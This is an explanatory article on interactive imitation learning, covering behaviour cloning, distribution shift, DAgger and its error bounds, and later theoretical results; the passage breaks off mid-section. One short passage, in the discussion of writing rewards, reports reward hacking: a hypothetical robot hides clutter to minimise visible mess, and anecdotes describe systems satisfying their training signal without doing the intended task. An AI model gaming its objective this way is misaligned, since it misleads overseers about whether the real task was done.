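# Interactive imitation learning: when the expert steps in, what the expert must supply, and whether a reward is needed

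## Copying an expert, and why a fixed set of demonstrations can fail

Interactive imitation learning is a form of machine learning in which a system learns a task from an expert who stays involved while it practises. The task usually takes many steps, such as driving a car or moving a robot arm. The expert may be a person, a program or another trained model. Depending on the method, the expert labels the right action for situations the system has reached, answers its requests for help, or temporarily takes over the controls. In ordinary imitation learning, the expert is recorded doing the task before training begins, and the system is then trained to copy the recorded actions without further help from the expert. Most interactive methods are designed to fix a well-known weakness of this simpler approach.

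### States, actions and rewards

Such tasks are usually described in time steps. At each step the system is in a *state* (for a car, its position, speed and surroundings) and picks an *action*, such as a steering angle, and the world then moves to a new state. The system's *policy* is the rule that picks an action from what the system observes, and is now usually a neural network. The *learner* is the policy in training. A run lasts T steps, and T is called the *horizon*.

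A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, and the sum of these numbers over a run is the *return*. A reward that defines success at the task is the *ground-truth reward*. Some authors use costs instead, which are rewards with the sign flipped. In reinforcement learning, the learner tries actions, and training shifts the policy toward those that bring a higher return. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive rewards for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative ones for breaking it. Many reinforcement learning algorithms also estimate a *Q-function*, Q(s, a), which is the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. For a car near the edge of the road, a competent driver's Q-function is high for steering back and low for carrying on toward the ditch.

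Imitation learning assumes that an expert's policy is worth copying and trains a learner to act as the expert would. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions with the expert in full control. *Imitation Learning*, a lecture from a University of Washington robotics course, presents the choice between reinforcement learning and imitation as a practical one. A designer who has a reward can use reinforcement learning, and a designer who has access to an expert can use imitation.

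### The trouble with writing a reward

Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) point out in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that "drive well" is much harder to write as a formula than to ask of a person. In practice, engineers often adjust a reward by hand until the learner behaves acceptably. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain the difficulty in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. A driving reward has to combine progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, passenger comfort and the effect on everyone else nearby into a single number, and passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators would weight these differently. Much of what matters also becomes clear only at the end of the trip, so the learner gets little guidance along the way.

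Designers tend to fill that gap with small rewards for behaviour they expect to help, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 published driving papers they reviewed. One of those papers penalised lane changes, which discourages the car from moving over even to get away from an erratic driver.

A learner trained on a flawed reward may also exploit the flaw. Dharna and colleagues describe a hypothetical household robot whose objective is to minimise visible clutter, and which could score well by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. They also collect 26 firsthand anecdotes of surprising behaviour from AI research, and in many of them a system satisfied its training signal without doing the task its designers intended.

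Training without a reward requires an expert who can do the task, is available, and acts through controls that the learner can also use. It also requires a measure of how far the learner's actions depart from the expert's. As Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022) observe in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, the true objective often exists only in the teacher's head. Training therefore minimises the measured departure instead, and relies on the assumption that a small departure means good performance. If the measure only counts disagreements, a harmless difference on an empty road counts as much as a dangerous one beside a cliff.

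### Behaviour cloning

The simplest form of imitation is *behaviour cloning*, supervised training on a fixed set of demonstrations with no further contact with the expert. The state is the input and the expert's action is the correct answer. *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) lists three common ways to score the fit. The first counts mismatches and suits discrete actions. The second squares the distance between the learner's action and the expert's, and suits continuous actions such as steering angles. The third applies when the policy outputs probabilities, and minimises −log π(a | s) averaged over the recorded pairs, where π(a | s) is the probability that policy π gives to the expert's action a in state s.

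The method dates back to the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau drove Carnegie Mellon's NavLab vehicle while a computer recorded coarse camera images and the matching steering angles. He then trained a small neural network, ALVINN, to predict the angle from the image. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) treats this as the founding work of the field and describes a simplified version in a racing video game, where the cloned driver fails about three or four times per lap.

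Bagnell attributes the learner's failure to the effect of its own actions on which images it saw next. Sooner or later it steered a little differently from the human, and the car left the middle of the road. The camera then showed a view that was rare in the demonstrations, because the human had rarely been there. The learner was more likely to err again on an unfamiliar view, and further errors led to even less familiar views. Bagnell rules out other explanations. The model was not too simple, because a linear predictor could match the human's steering well. It had not memorised its training data, since its error on recordings kept out of training was close to its error on the rest. A much larger set of recordings did not help either.

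This is *distribution shift*, the gap between the states in the training data and those the learner reaches by its own actions. Celemin and colleagues call it covariate shift. The problem does not arise in this form in ordinary supervised learning, where a wrong label on one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next.

### How much a small error can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the possible damage grows with the square of the horizon. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as follows. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of running policy π for T steps. Let ε be the rate at which the learner picks a different action from the expert, measured on the states the expert visits.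 Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

Over one of the expert's runs, the learner would disagree with the expert Tε times on average. Each disagreement can, at worst, spoil all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. The square comes from multiplying Tε by T, which gives T²ε.

Take runs of T = 100 steps and an error rate of ε = 0.01. A learner that agrees with the expert 99% of the time looks excellent on recorded data, and one would hope for about Tε = 1 bad step per run. But the bound allows T²ε = 100² × 0.01 = 100 bad steps, which is every step in the run, so it guarantees nothing here.

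The bound is nearly tight, since Janson gives a small example that comes within one point of it. The expert's first action leads to a good state, where the expert stays and collects a reward of 1 on each of the 99 remaining steps. The learner has copied the expert perfectly in the good state but picks the wrong first action. That is one error in 100 steps, so ε is 0.01 as before. The wrong action leads to a third state that appears in no demonstration, and there the learner repeats an action that the expert would not choose. The learner's return is 0, compared with 99 for the expert.

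In most tasks, mistakes do less damage than in this one, and how much less depends on whether they can be undone. Suppose the learner has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and can never recover. It can then expect to lose about 37 of the 100 steps. If the car is always back in its lane one step after a slip, the expected loss is 1 step. The error rate on recorded data is therefore rather little help in predicting how well a policy will drive. It doesn't measure what happens after a mistake, and a competent driver's recordings contain few mistakes to learn from.

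Later theory includes both better and worse results than the quadratic bound. With discrete actions, that bound is the worst case, and a different training loss may remove the harmful dependence on the horizon altogether, according to the summary in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). With continuous actions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some settings that look harmless, with a simple expert and a simple learner, the learner's error when it acts on its own can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. Changing the learning procedure alone does not fix this, so the work on action chunking turns to other remedies, such as having the policy commit to several actions at a time, or adding disturbances while the expert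 demonstrates so that the recordings include recoveries. The University of Washington lecture points out that adding disturbances requires an expert who can do the task while being knocked off course.

Behaviour cloning is still useful. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, cites a comparison across eight robot manipulation tasks in which human demonstrations were enough to solve some tasks that the competing reinforcement learning methods could not. The comparison also found that low error on held-out recordings did not guarantee success at the task, much as the bound suggests.

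### Two questions to ask of a method

If demonstrations fail because the expert never visited the learner's states, an obvious answer is to get the expert's input in those states. There are many ways to do this, and two questions help distinguish them.

The first is what the method requires of the expert. Some methods need the expert to give the right action for every state, including states where someone else is in control. Others need someone who watches the whole time and reacts quickly, or just someone who responds when asked for help. Some require the expert to perform the task well, while others require little more than the ability to recognise when something is going wrong.

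The second is whether a task reward is used anywhere. A method is *reward-free* if its policy update never uses the ground-truth reward. The update may still use a *proxy signal*, a number derived from the expert's behaviour, such as minus one just before the human takes the wheel. Because the label describes only the update, a reward-free method may still depend on a task reward elsewhere, for instance in training the program that acts as the expert.

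### A ten-step drive

A short drive illustrates the differences. The learner steers and stays in its lane for three steps. At step 4 it starts to drift toward the shoulder. A human in the driver's seat takes over at step 7, steers the car back through step 9, and returns control to the learner at step 10. Steps 7 to 9 are a *takeover*, an intervention in which the expert's actions replace the learner's.

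Gao and colleagues recommend keeping the stretches before, during and after an intervention separate in the data, so that nobody credits the policy with the human's corrections. Here those stretches last six steps, three steps and one step. The learner was driving throughout the first stretch, but only steps 1 to 3 were fine. The human reacted three steps after the drift began, and the log has no mark at step 4. Anyone who wants to train on the drift, or exclude it, has to guess where it started.

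Behaviour cloning would record nothing from this drive, because its data collection ended before the learner took the wheel.

### Who calls in the expert

The most common way to sort interactive methods is by what prompts the expert to step in. As Celemin and colleagues recounted in 2022, many of these methods descend from DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. In DAgger, the expert supplies an action for every state the learner visits. This is often impractical for a human expert, since a robot may choose many actions per second and people make mistakes when they label at that pace. Later variants therefore changed the *gate*, the rule that decides at each step whether the expert or the learner is in control.

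In *human-gated* methods the human decides when a takeover starts and ends, as in the ten-step drive. The person can stop dangerous behaviour at once but must watch constantly. In *robot-gated* methods the learner decides when to request a takeover, based on an estimate of its uncertainty or of the risk ahead. This lets one person supervise several robots, but someone who has been attending to other things needs a moment to take over, and a learner whose estimate is too low may not request help at all.

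In October 2026 Gao and colleagues still sort the field into expert queries, robot-gated requests and human-gated takeovers, and describe the choice as a trade-off between coverage of the learner's states, safety and the expert's effort. Effort matters more as the number of robots grows. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) argues for automating the request because constant watching is burdensome and hard to extend to fleets, but notes that a learned gate may need retraining as the policy changes. A few recent systems fit none of the three groups. *BlenDAgger* (2026) has no gate and mixes the human's corrections with the policy's actions, so the human and the policy steer at the same time.

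Gao and colleagues treat who may start an intervention as separate from how much weight each recorded sample gets in training. For example, two human-gated methods could collect the same ten-step drive and train on different parts of it.

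## Labelling every state the learner visits: DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, alternates between letting the learner act and retraining it on the actions the expert specifies for the states the learner reached.

### One round at a time

Training runs for N rounds. Let π* be the expert's policy and π̂ᵢ the learner's policy at the start of round i. The data set D starts out empty. Ross and colleagues then repeat five steps:

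1. Form the mixture πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ. At each time step a weighted coin picks who acts: the expert with probability βᵢ, the learner otherwise.
2. Run this mixture for T steps, once or several times, and record the states it visits.
3. Have the expert label every recorded state s with the action π*(s), no matter who was in control there.
4. Add the new pairs of states and labels to D, which keeps the pairs from all earlier rounds.
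5. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D by ordinary supervised learning.

After the last round, the designer compares all the policies on validation data and keeps the best one.

The first round usually has β₁ = 1, so the expert chooses every action and the round is plain behaviour cloning. Early policies make many mistakes and reach states that a better policy would never reach, so it can help to let the expert keep choosing some of the actions for the next few rounds. The theory requires only that the average of β over the rounds tend to zero, and a natural choice is βᵢ = pⁱ⁻¹. With p = 0.5, the expert chooses all the actions in round one, about half in round two and about a quarter in round three.

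The simplest version sets β to 1 in the first round and 0 in every later one, so from the second round onward the learner chooses every action and the expert only labels the states visited. Ross and colleagues report that this version, which has no parameter to tune, often works best.

In the ten-step drive, DAgger would have produced ten labels. At steps 4, 5 and 6 the human would have entered "steer back" while the car kept drifting, and nobody would later have to guess where the drift began. The car would not have returned to its lane at step 7, though, because the system records the labels without executing them.

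Choosing the final policy doesn't require a task score either. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) explain that the "best" policy is the one that most closely mimics the expert in the states it reaches itself. Their paper, *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, applied DAgger, previously used on video games, to a real drone. Checking which policy is best takes more expert labels. If collecting them is impractical, the designer can pick one of the N policies at random, and the guarantee below still holds on average.

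### What the guarantee promises

The main theorem of the 2011 paper bounds the cost of some policy in the sequence:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + O(1).

J and T mean the same as in the quadratic bound for behaviour cloning, and O(1) is a remainder that does not grow with T. However, ε is now the error rate of the best single policy the learner could have chosen, measured on the states visited over all the rounds. In the earlier bound, it was an error rate on the expert's states.

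The new quantity, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over. In any given state, the cost an action adds is the difference between two runs: one in which the learner takes that action and the expert drives from the next step to the end, and one in which the expert drives from the current step on. The value of u is the largest such difference over all actions, time steps and states the learner can reach. On a wide, empty road, a bad turn of the wheel might lead to three poor steps before a competent driver has the car centred again, so u = 3. Beside a cliff, one bad turn can make every remaining step a poor one.

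The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Imagine 101 drivers on a 100-step road. Driver 0 is the expert. Driver 1 lets the learner take the first step and the expert the other 99, driver 2 gives the learner two steps, and so on up to driver 100, who is the learner alone. Now compare drivers 41 and 42. For 41 steps both are the learner, so they reach the same states equally often. From step 43 on both are the expert. They differ only at step 42, and only if the learner and the expert would choose different actions there, in which case the extra cost is at most u. Let εₜ be the chance of a disagreement at step t. Adding up the 100 comparisons gives

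J(learner) − J(expert) ≤ u(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε₁₀₀) = uTε,

where ε is the average of the εₜ.

All the disagreements in this sum occur in states that the learner reached by its own driving, which is where DAgger collects its labels.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the learner disagrees with the expert about once per run. If u = 3, the bound allows 3 extra bad steps, apart from the remainder. If u = 100, it allows 100, the same as the quadratic bound for behaviour cloning, and both are useless because the run has only 100 steps. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be this weak. DAgger's theoretical advantage depends on an expert who can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps.

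Each new policy trains on states that its predecessors visited, but the replacement argument requires a low error rate on the states the new policy will visit itself. Ross and colleagues close this gap with a result from online learning, the study of algorithms that must make each choice before its loss is known. In round i the algorithm commits to π̂ᵢ, and its loss is that policy's disagreement with the expert on the states collected in that round. Retraining on all past data is a known strategy called Follow-the-Leader. Under suitable conditions it has *no regret*, meaning that over many rounds the average loss of the policies it chose comes arbitrarily close to that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. At least one policy in the sequence must do as well as the average, and the theorem is about that policy.

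The conditions are fairly demanding. The training loss must be strongly convex, which means roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Linear models with a standard penalty on large weights meet this condition, but deep networks don't. The number of rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to uT, or about 300 rounds in the first example, ignoring constants and logarithms. Published experiments have worked with far fewer.

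DAgger's guarantee is also relative to the best policy available on the states it happened to collect. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) gives an example where those states lead it to the worse policy. A robot descends through three forks and can learn only "always left" or "always right". The expert goes left at every fork, but if the robot has strayed right at the first, the expert would go right at the next two. If a few unlucky demonstrations start the learner on "always right", every run is labelled left, right, right. "Always right" matches two of the three labels, so retraining selects it every time, however long DAgger runs. Behaviour cloning with enough demonstrations finds the better policy, "always left". The learner in this example is extremely limited, and the chance of such a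 start shrinks quickly as the number of initial demonstrations grows, but the example shows that agreement with the expert in bad states can outweigh the mistake that led there.

### No reward, but an expert for every state

None of the five steps uses a reward or a task cost. Training minimises disagreement with the expert, measured as in behaviour cloning. The task cost appears only in the theorem, which holds for any cost between 0 and 1 per step. The cost can therefore reflect what the passengers, the manufacturer or the regulator care about. In each case, a learner that rarely disagrees with the expert in the states it visits will do nearly as well as the expert, provided that u is small under the same cost. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, lecture notes by Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), even defines imitation learning by the absence of a reward function.

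Without a cost, a designer can't calculate u, and so knows the form of the guarantee but usually not its size. Training also can't give more weight to the disagreements with the expert that do the most damage. A later method, AggreVaTe, does weight them this way, but it needs the cost to do so.

In place of a reward, DAgger needs an expert who can name the right action in any state the learner gets into. Someone who demonstrates parking only has to park the car well once, but a DAgger expert has to know which way to turn the wheel when the car is at an odd angle with one tyre on the kerb, a position the expert would never have got into. The expert's skill in such positions also affects the bound. If the expert cannot rescue the car from there, u is large, and even a learner that copies every label correctly will fail to rescue it.

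### The first three experiments

Ross and colleagues tried the algorithm on two video games and a reading task. The experts in the three had little in common.

In Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game, the expert was a person with an analog joystick. The kart moved at a fixed speed around a track floating in space, so it could fall off at any point. A linear model set the steering five times per second from a shrunken image of the screen. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 labelled images, and β was zero after the first round. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the human's laps were nearly all alike. With SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that switches at random among several policies, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

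The expert in Super Mario Bros. was a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the exact consequences of each future action. The learner saw only features of the screen and its own recent moves, and decided five times per second which of four buttons to press. Each of the 20 rounds added 5,000 data points from randomly generated stages. The score was the distance Mario covered, out of a maximum of about 4,200 to 4,300. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings contained no examples of escaping one at close range.

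With the parameter-free version of DAgger, Mario travelled an average distance of 2,980. Halving β each round raised this to 3,030, perhaps because the planner's occasional moves freed Mario when he was stuck and made the early data more varied. Multiplying β by 0.9 each round made learning much slower. The planner still chose about 13% of the actions in round 20, so the data never came from the learner's play alone.

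The third task was to read handwritten words letter by letter, using the previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Ross and colleagues split about 6,600 words into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. A classifier that read each letter separately got 82% of them right. Training with the correct previous letter as the clue, which amounts to behaviour cloning, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trains on the learner's own guesses, reached 85.5%. The "expert" here is the answer key. A wrong guess changes one of the clues but not the correct next letter, so errors have little chance to compound and DAgger's gain is modest.

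Only the racing game tested whether a person can supply the labels the algorithm requires, and only for a single control. The planner could label any number of states without tiring, and it used information that no human player has.

### Programs as experts

DAgger works well when the expert is a program that can label any state on request, and much of its current use is of this kind. Robot researchers first train a *teacher*, a policy with access to the simulator's full state, and then use it to label states for a *student* that will have only a camera and joint sensors. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) describes this as common practice for legged robots that see the terrain. The paper's own training schedule linearly lowers the probability of executing the teacher's action from one to zero.

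A teacher of this kind also allows a clean test of DAgger's central claim. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to push clutter aside until it could grasp a target object. The student loses sight of objects when the arm blocks the camera, while the teacher always knows where they are. The student succeeded in 66.7% of 511 simulated test scenes when trained with 26,373 labels on states the teacher had visited, and in 87.8% with the same number of labels on states that students had visited. Increasing the number of labels on the teacher's states to 111,555 raised success only to 78.8%, while three rounds of DAgger with the same total reached 90.7%. The choice of states to label therefore mattered more than the number of labels, and the first round of DAgger brought most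 of the gain.

The student in this experiment never trains on a reward, but the teacher did, with a score for how graspable the target had become.

A different problem arises when the teacher sees more than the student. Boyalakuntla and colleagues note that two situations may look identical to the student but require different actions. The student then receives conflicting labels for the same observation, and further labelling cannot reduce its error rate ε below a certain level. In *RAIL* (2026), a DAgger student scored 0.38 on one task and 0.15 on another, while its teacher scored 1.00 on both. Students trained by reinforcement learning also scored 1.00 on both, so the tasks were possible for a student.

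### People as labellers

Parameter-free DAgger is also hard for human experts, because people steer by watching how the car responds, and here the car does not respond to their steering. In the 2012 drone experiments, for example, a small quadrotor flew among trees on its own policy while a pilot moved a joystick to show what it should have done. The pilot could easily tell which way to turn but not how hard, and tended to move the joystick too far. The pilot also had to react to what the drone did instead of planning ahead, so the labels came late, and later still at higher speeds.

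Ross and colleagues worked around both problems. They drew a line on the pilot's screen to show roughly where the current command would lead, and they replayed the video at a third of its speed so that the pilot could label it after the flight. They also let the pilot take over before a crash, so the data left out the worst states. The method worked with these changes, and after three rounds in a dense forest the drone flew about 40 metres on average between failures, compared with about 80 for the pilot.

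Laskey and colleagues measured the effect with ten students, who taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations to train one policy, and labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts on half-speed video to train another. The policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained with labels about 40%.

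The robot's attempts also led into more awkward positions, so this gap alone does not show that the labels were bad. In a more direct follow-up test, five of the students drove the arm themselves and then tried to reproduce their own commands in the labelling interface. Their labels correlated with their original commands at 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm. Five people is a small sample, but 0.22 means that the extension labels captured little of what the same person had done at the controls. In a simulated grid world, by contrast, learners trained with either way of collecting data still reached the expert's performance when the labels were randomly wrong 30% of the time. Enough data averages out random mistakes, but not a consistent one such as a pilot's habit of turning too far.

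If the coin gives the human some of the steps, the car responds to the driver part of the time. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger*, which introduced a human-gated alternative, that this makes the driver's labels worse. Control switches back and forth many times per second, so the car follows the wheel only now and then, which feels to the driver like lag in the steering. People respond to lag by overcorrecting, as pilots do when they set an aircraft oscillating by trying to steady it, and the overcorrections end up in the data as labels. A larger β gives the driver more control, but it also moves the method back toward behaviour cloning.

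Kelly and colleagues tested DAgger on a simulated driving task with a human expert and a β that started at 0.85. Its performance became unstable in the later rounds, as the learner's share of the driving grew. They suspect that perceived lag made the labels worse, though they did not measure label quality. In their short test on a real car, DAgger still did better than cloning, leaving the road once while cloning left it six times, but the test included too little driving to conclude much.

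More recent evidence suggests that the trouble comes from abrupt switching rather than from shared control itself. *BlenDAgger* averages the human's action with the policy's during a correction, whereas DAgger would choose one of the two at random. In a simulated coffee-making task, a fixed half-and-half blend took a median of 1.15 seconds to bring the robot close to what the human commanded, compared with 0.15 seconds when the human had full control. Despite this lag, after three rounds the policy trained on blended actions succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 5% for the policy trained on full takeovers. The demonstrators were two of the system's developers, who had practice with it, and the comparison did not include DAgger's random switching.

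Many robotics groups avoid the labelling problem by no longer labelling every state, but still call their method DAgger. *RePO-VLA* (2026) instead calls its baseline "DAgger-style" because the expert takes over after something has gone wrong and demonstrates the rest of the task, so the states that led up to the failure get no labels.

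## What access to an expert buys in theory

Labeling an action for DAgger usually takes the expert more effort than demonstrating one, because the expert has to judge situations that someone else created. The 2011 theorem gave a reason to make that effort. Cloning's possible loss grows with the square of the horizon T, while DAgger's grows with uT, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert then takes over. Later theorems weaken this reason in some settings and supply new ones in others. Much depends on how a theorem measures the expert's effort (in whole runs, single labels or requests for help) and on whether the learner can represent the expert's policy at all.

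### When cloning escapes the square

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, −log π(a | s) added up over the recorded pairs. They assume that the expert always picks the same action in the same state, and that the expert's policy is one of the finitely many candidates in the learner's policy class Π. The second assumption is called *realizability*. Let n be the number of demonstrations and R the largest possible total cost of a run. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

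J(learner) − J(expert) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

If the loss at each step can be as large as 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly with the horizon. If only the outcome counts, with a loss of 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, then R = 1 and the bound does not depend on the horizon.

The older analysis starts from the error rate per step, while Foster and colleagues start from the share of runs that contain any disagreement. The learner and the expert pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the share of the expert's runs in which the learner would have disagreed somewhere equals the share of the learner's own runs in which it does. The learner does as well as the expert on a run without a disagreement, and falls short by at most R on a run with one.

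Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps each, and training picks a candidate that matches every recorded action. A candidate that disagrees with the expert in more than 1% of runs has a probability of at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of matching all the demonstrations. The chance that any of the 1,000 candidates does so despite disagreeing that often is under 5%. So the learner very probably disagrees with the expert in at most 1% of runs, and loses at most 1 step per run on average. With 1% as the error rate per step instead, the older bound would give T²ε = 100 steps.

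The older bound is still correct for the learner it describes. In Janson's example, however, a single demonstration would show that the learner's first action is wrong, so training can produce such a learner only if it fails to fit the data or if no candidate matches the expert.

In the example with 1,000 candidates, counting mismatches works as well as the logarithmic loss because the fit is perfect. The choice of loss matters when training stops before reaching the best fit. Foster and colleagues show that a leftover training error can then lower the learner's total reward by up to RT times that error if the loss counts mismatches, but by only about R times that error under the logarithmic loss.

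The result also requires that log |Π| not grow with the horizon T. This is plausible when one network picks the actions at every step, as in nearly all practical work. If each step has a separate policy, log |Π| grows in proportion to T, and the quadratic dependence on T returns for costs of up to 1 per step.

Foster and colleagues trained clones of a simulated walking robot and of an Atari game player, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. The loss, measured relative to the expert's score, did not grow with the horizon. It did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings call for a more complex policy. In each experiment the clone had the same network architecture as its expert, which ensured realizability.

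### What remains of the case for DAgger

Under the same assumptions, DAgger's loss is at most of order uT log |Π| / n, where n now counts runs the expert has labelled from start to finish. If each step's loss is at most 1, cloning achieves T log |Π| / n. DAgger's guarantee is therefore better only if u is well below 1, meaning that even the worst single mistake adds less to the total loss than one bad step.

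A better interactive method would not change this in general. For any T and n, Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and u = 1. Every method, interactive or not, loses at least a constant times T/n on average on some version of this task. Experts who choose their actions partly at random are harder to copy. In the worst case, the learner needs on the order of T² runs to copy them, even if it can query the expert.

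Interaction can help when each time step has its own policy. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies tasks with a finite set of states S. A learner that copies the expert wherever it has seen the expert act loses at most about |S|T² log(n)/n. No method can guarantee better than order |S|T²/n, even if it can query the expert in the states it visits.

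The expert must thus be able to recover from mistakes, since access alone is not enough. Foster and colleagues credit Rajaraman and co-authors with showing that the factor T² then falls to uT, for example from 10,000 to 300 when T = 100 and u = 3. Rajaraman and colleagues caution that a no-regret guarantee like DAgger's need not translate into an equally strong statistical one, because the error of the best available policy is hard to evaluate.

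Foster and colleagues describe two more ways interaction can help, using examples they admit are somewhat contrived. In one, the task has two steps. The expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, and its second corrects any first action by a simple rule. A clone has to learn the pattern, which can take arbitrarily many demonstrations, but a DAgger learner can get the first action wrong and learn the correction from a few runs.

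In the other example, the expert never visits one particular state, but its answer there would reveal which candidate policy is right. A learner that deliberately goes to that state needs only a few runs. DAgger gains nothing, because it only collects labels in states its current policy reaches.

### Paying by the label

These comparisons charge for whole runs. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, charge for each labelled state, and under this accounting interaction has a clear advantage. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, gets the expert's action for that state alone, and updates the policy before the next run. They keep the assumptions of a deterministic expert and realizability. After N labels, the loss is at most of order

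uT log |Π| / N.

The N here counts single labels, whereas the n in DAgger's bound counts runs of T labels each. Neighbouring states in a run tend to be similar, so the learner may gain little more from 100 labels in one run than from a single label. STAGGER takes each label from a new run of an updated policy.

Let one demonstrated state-action pair cost 1 unit and one interactive label cost C units, with C at least 1. Take T = R = 100, a logarithmic factor of 10 and a budget of 10,000 units, and ignore other constants. The budget buys 100 demonstrations, for which cloning's bound is 100 × 10 / 100 = 10 bad steps per run. The bounds for STAGGER are:

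| Price of a label (C) | Labels bought | Bad steps allowed if u = 3 | Bad steps allowed if u = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3 | 100 (the whole run) |
| 100 | 100 | 30 | no guarantee |

A label breaks even at R/u times the price of a demonstrated action. That is about 33 times the price on the forgiving road, where u = 3. Beside the cliff, where u = 100, labels have no advantage even at the same price.

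Li and Zhang's comparison does not count how many times the policy must be run, so it suits simulators much better than real roads. To collect 10,000 labels, STAGGER needs 10,000 runs by a partly trained learner, while cloning needs 100 runs by a competent driver.

The STAGGER experiments used four simulated walking and running tasks of 1,000 steps, with neural networks as experts. On several of these tasks, STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. Because the actions were continuous and the theorem covers discrete ones, the experiments support the general idea more than the exact bound.

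Li and Zhang also analyse a hybrid, WARM-STAGGER, which discards every candidate policy that contradicts the demonstrations before it requests any labels. They construct a task where this beats using demonstrations or interactive labels alone. The expert walks along a cliff edge and occasionally slips onto a safe slope. A wrong move on the edge is fatal. On the slope, a wrong move leads to a rest area that the expert never enters, so a policy cloned from the demonstrations has no examples of how to leave it. STAGGER starts with no demonstrations and keeps falling off the cliff before it has seen much of the edge. The hybrid learns the edge from demonstrations and needs only a few interactive labels to learn the way out of the rest area.

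### When the learner cannot copy the expert

Realizability is a strong assumption. According to Foster and colleagues, if even the best candidate disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε on the expert's states, cloning that counts mismatches can again lose as much as RTε. They also prove a bound without the factor T for the logarithmic loss, but it requires some candidate to be close to the expert over whole runs. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites another estimator for this case, whose guarantee also depends on a distance between the two policies' distributions over runs.

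Many practical learners are in this position. The robot arm in Boyalakuntla and colleagues' study, for example, learned from a teacher that saw more than the arm did. The advantage they found for labels on the student's own states is therefore compatible with the theorem on cloning.

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove that interaction can weaken the requirements on what the learner can represent. Suppose a driver passes a traffic cone on the left or the right depending on mood. Predicting the side may be very hard, but if both sides are equally safe, the learner only needs to know that they are. Their algorithm, OVI, requires the learner to be able to represent the expert's Q-function, but not the expert's policy.

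OVI starts with a set of candidate Q-functions that includes the true one, but it never observes the true Q-function or any reward. It searches for a policy that does about as well as the expert under every candidate, on the states the learner visits. It chooses the policy for step 1 first, then for step 2, and so on. The states reached at a given step depend only on earlier decisions, so they do not shift while OVI chooses the policy for that step.

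The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate Q-functions and does not depend on the complexity of the expert's policy. Viano and colleagues also prove that no method restricted to demonstrations can achieve this under the same assumption. The amount of data such a method needs grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the class of expert policies.

The guarantee is far too loose for planning how many queries to make. Its bound grows with T⁵ and with the fourth power of the largest return. For 100 steps with a reward of up to 1 each, these two factors alone multiply to 10¹⁸. In the paper's experiments, ten rounds of queries were enough for OVI to outperform both cloning and DAgger, and its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

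### Asking when the plausible experts disagree

The learners discussed so far all get a fresh start after each run, which isn't possible when a car has been wrecked on a real road. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) considers a single run that never resets, in which the learner decides at every step whether to act or to hand control to the expert (called the "demonstrator" in the paper).

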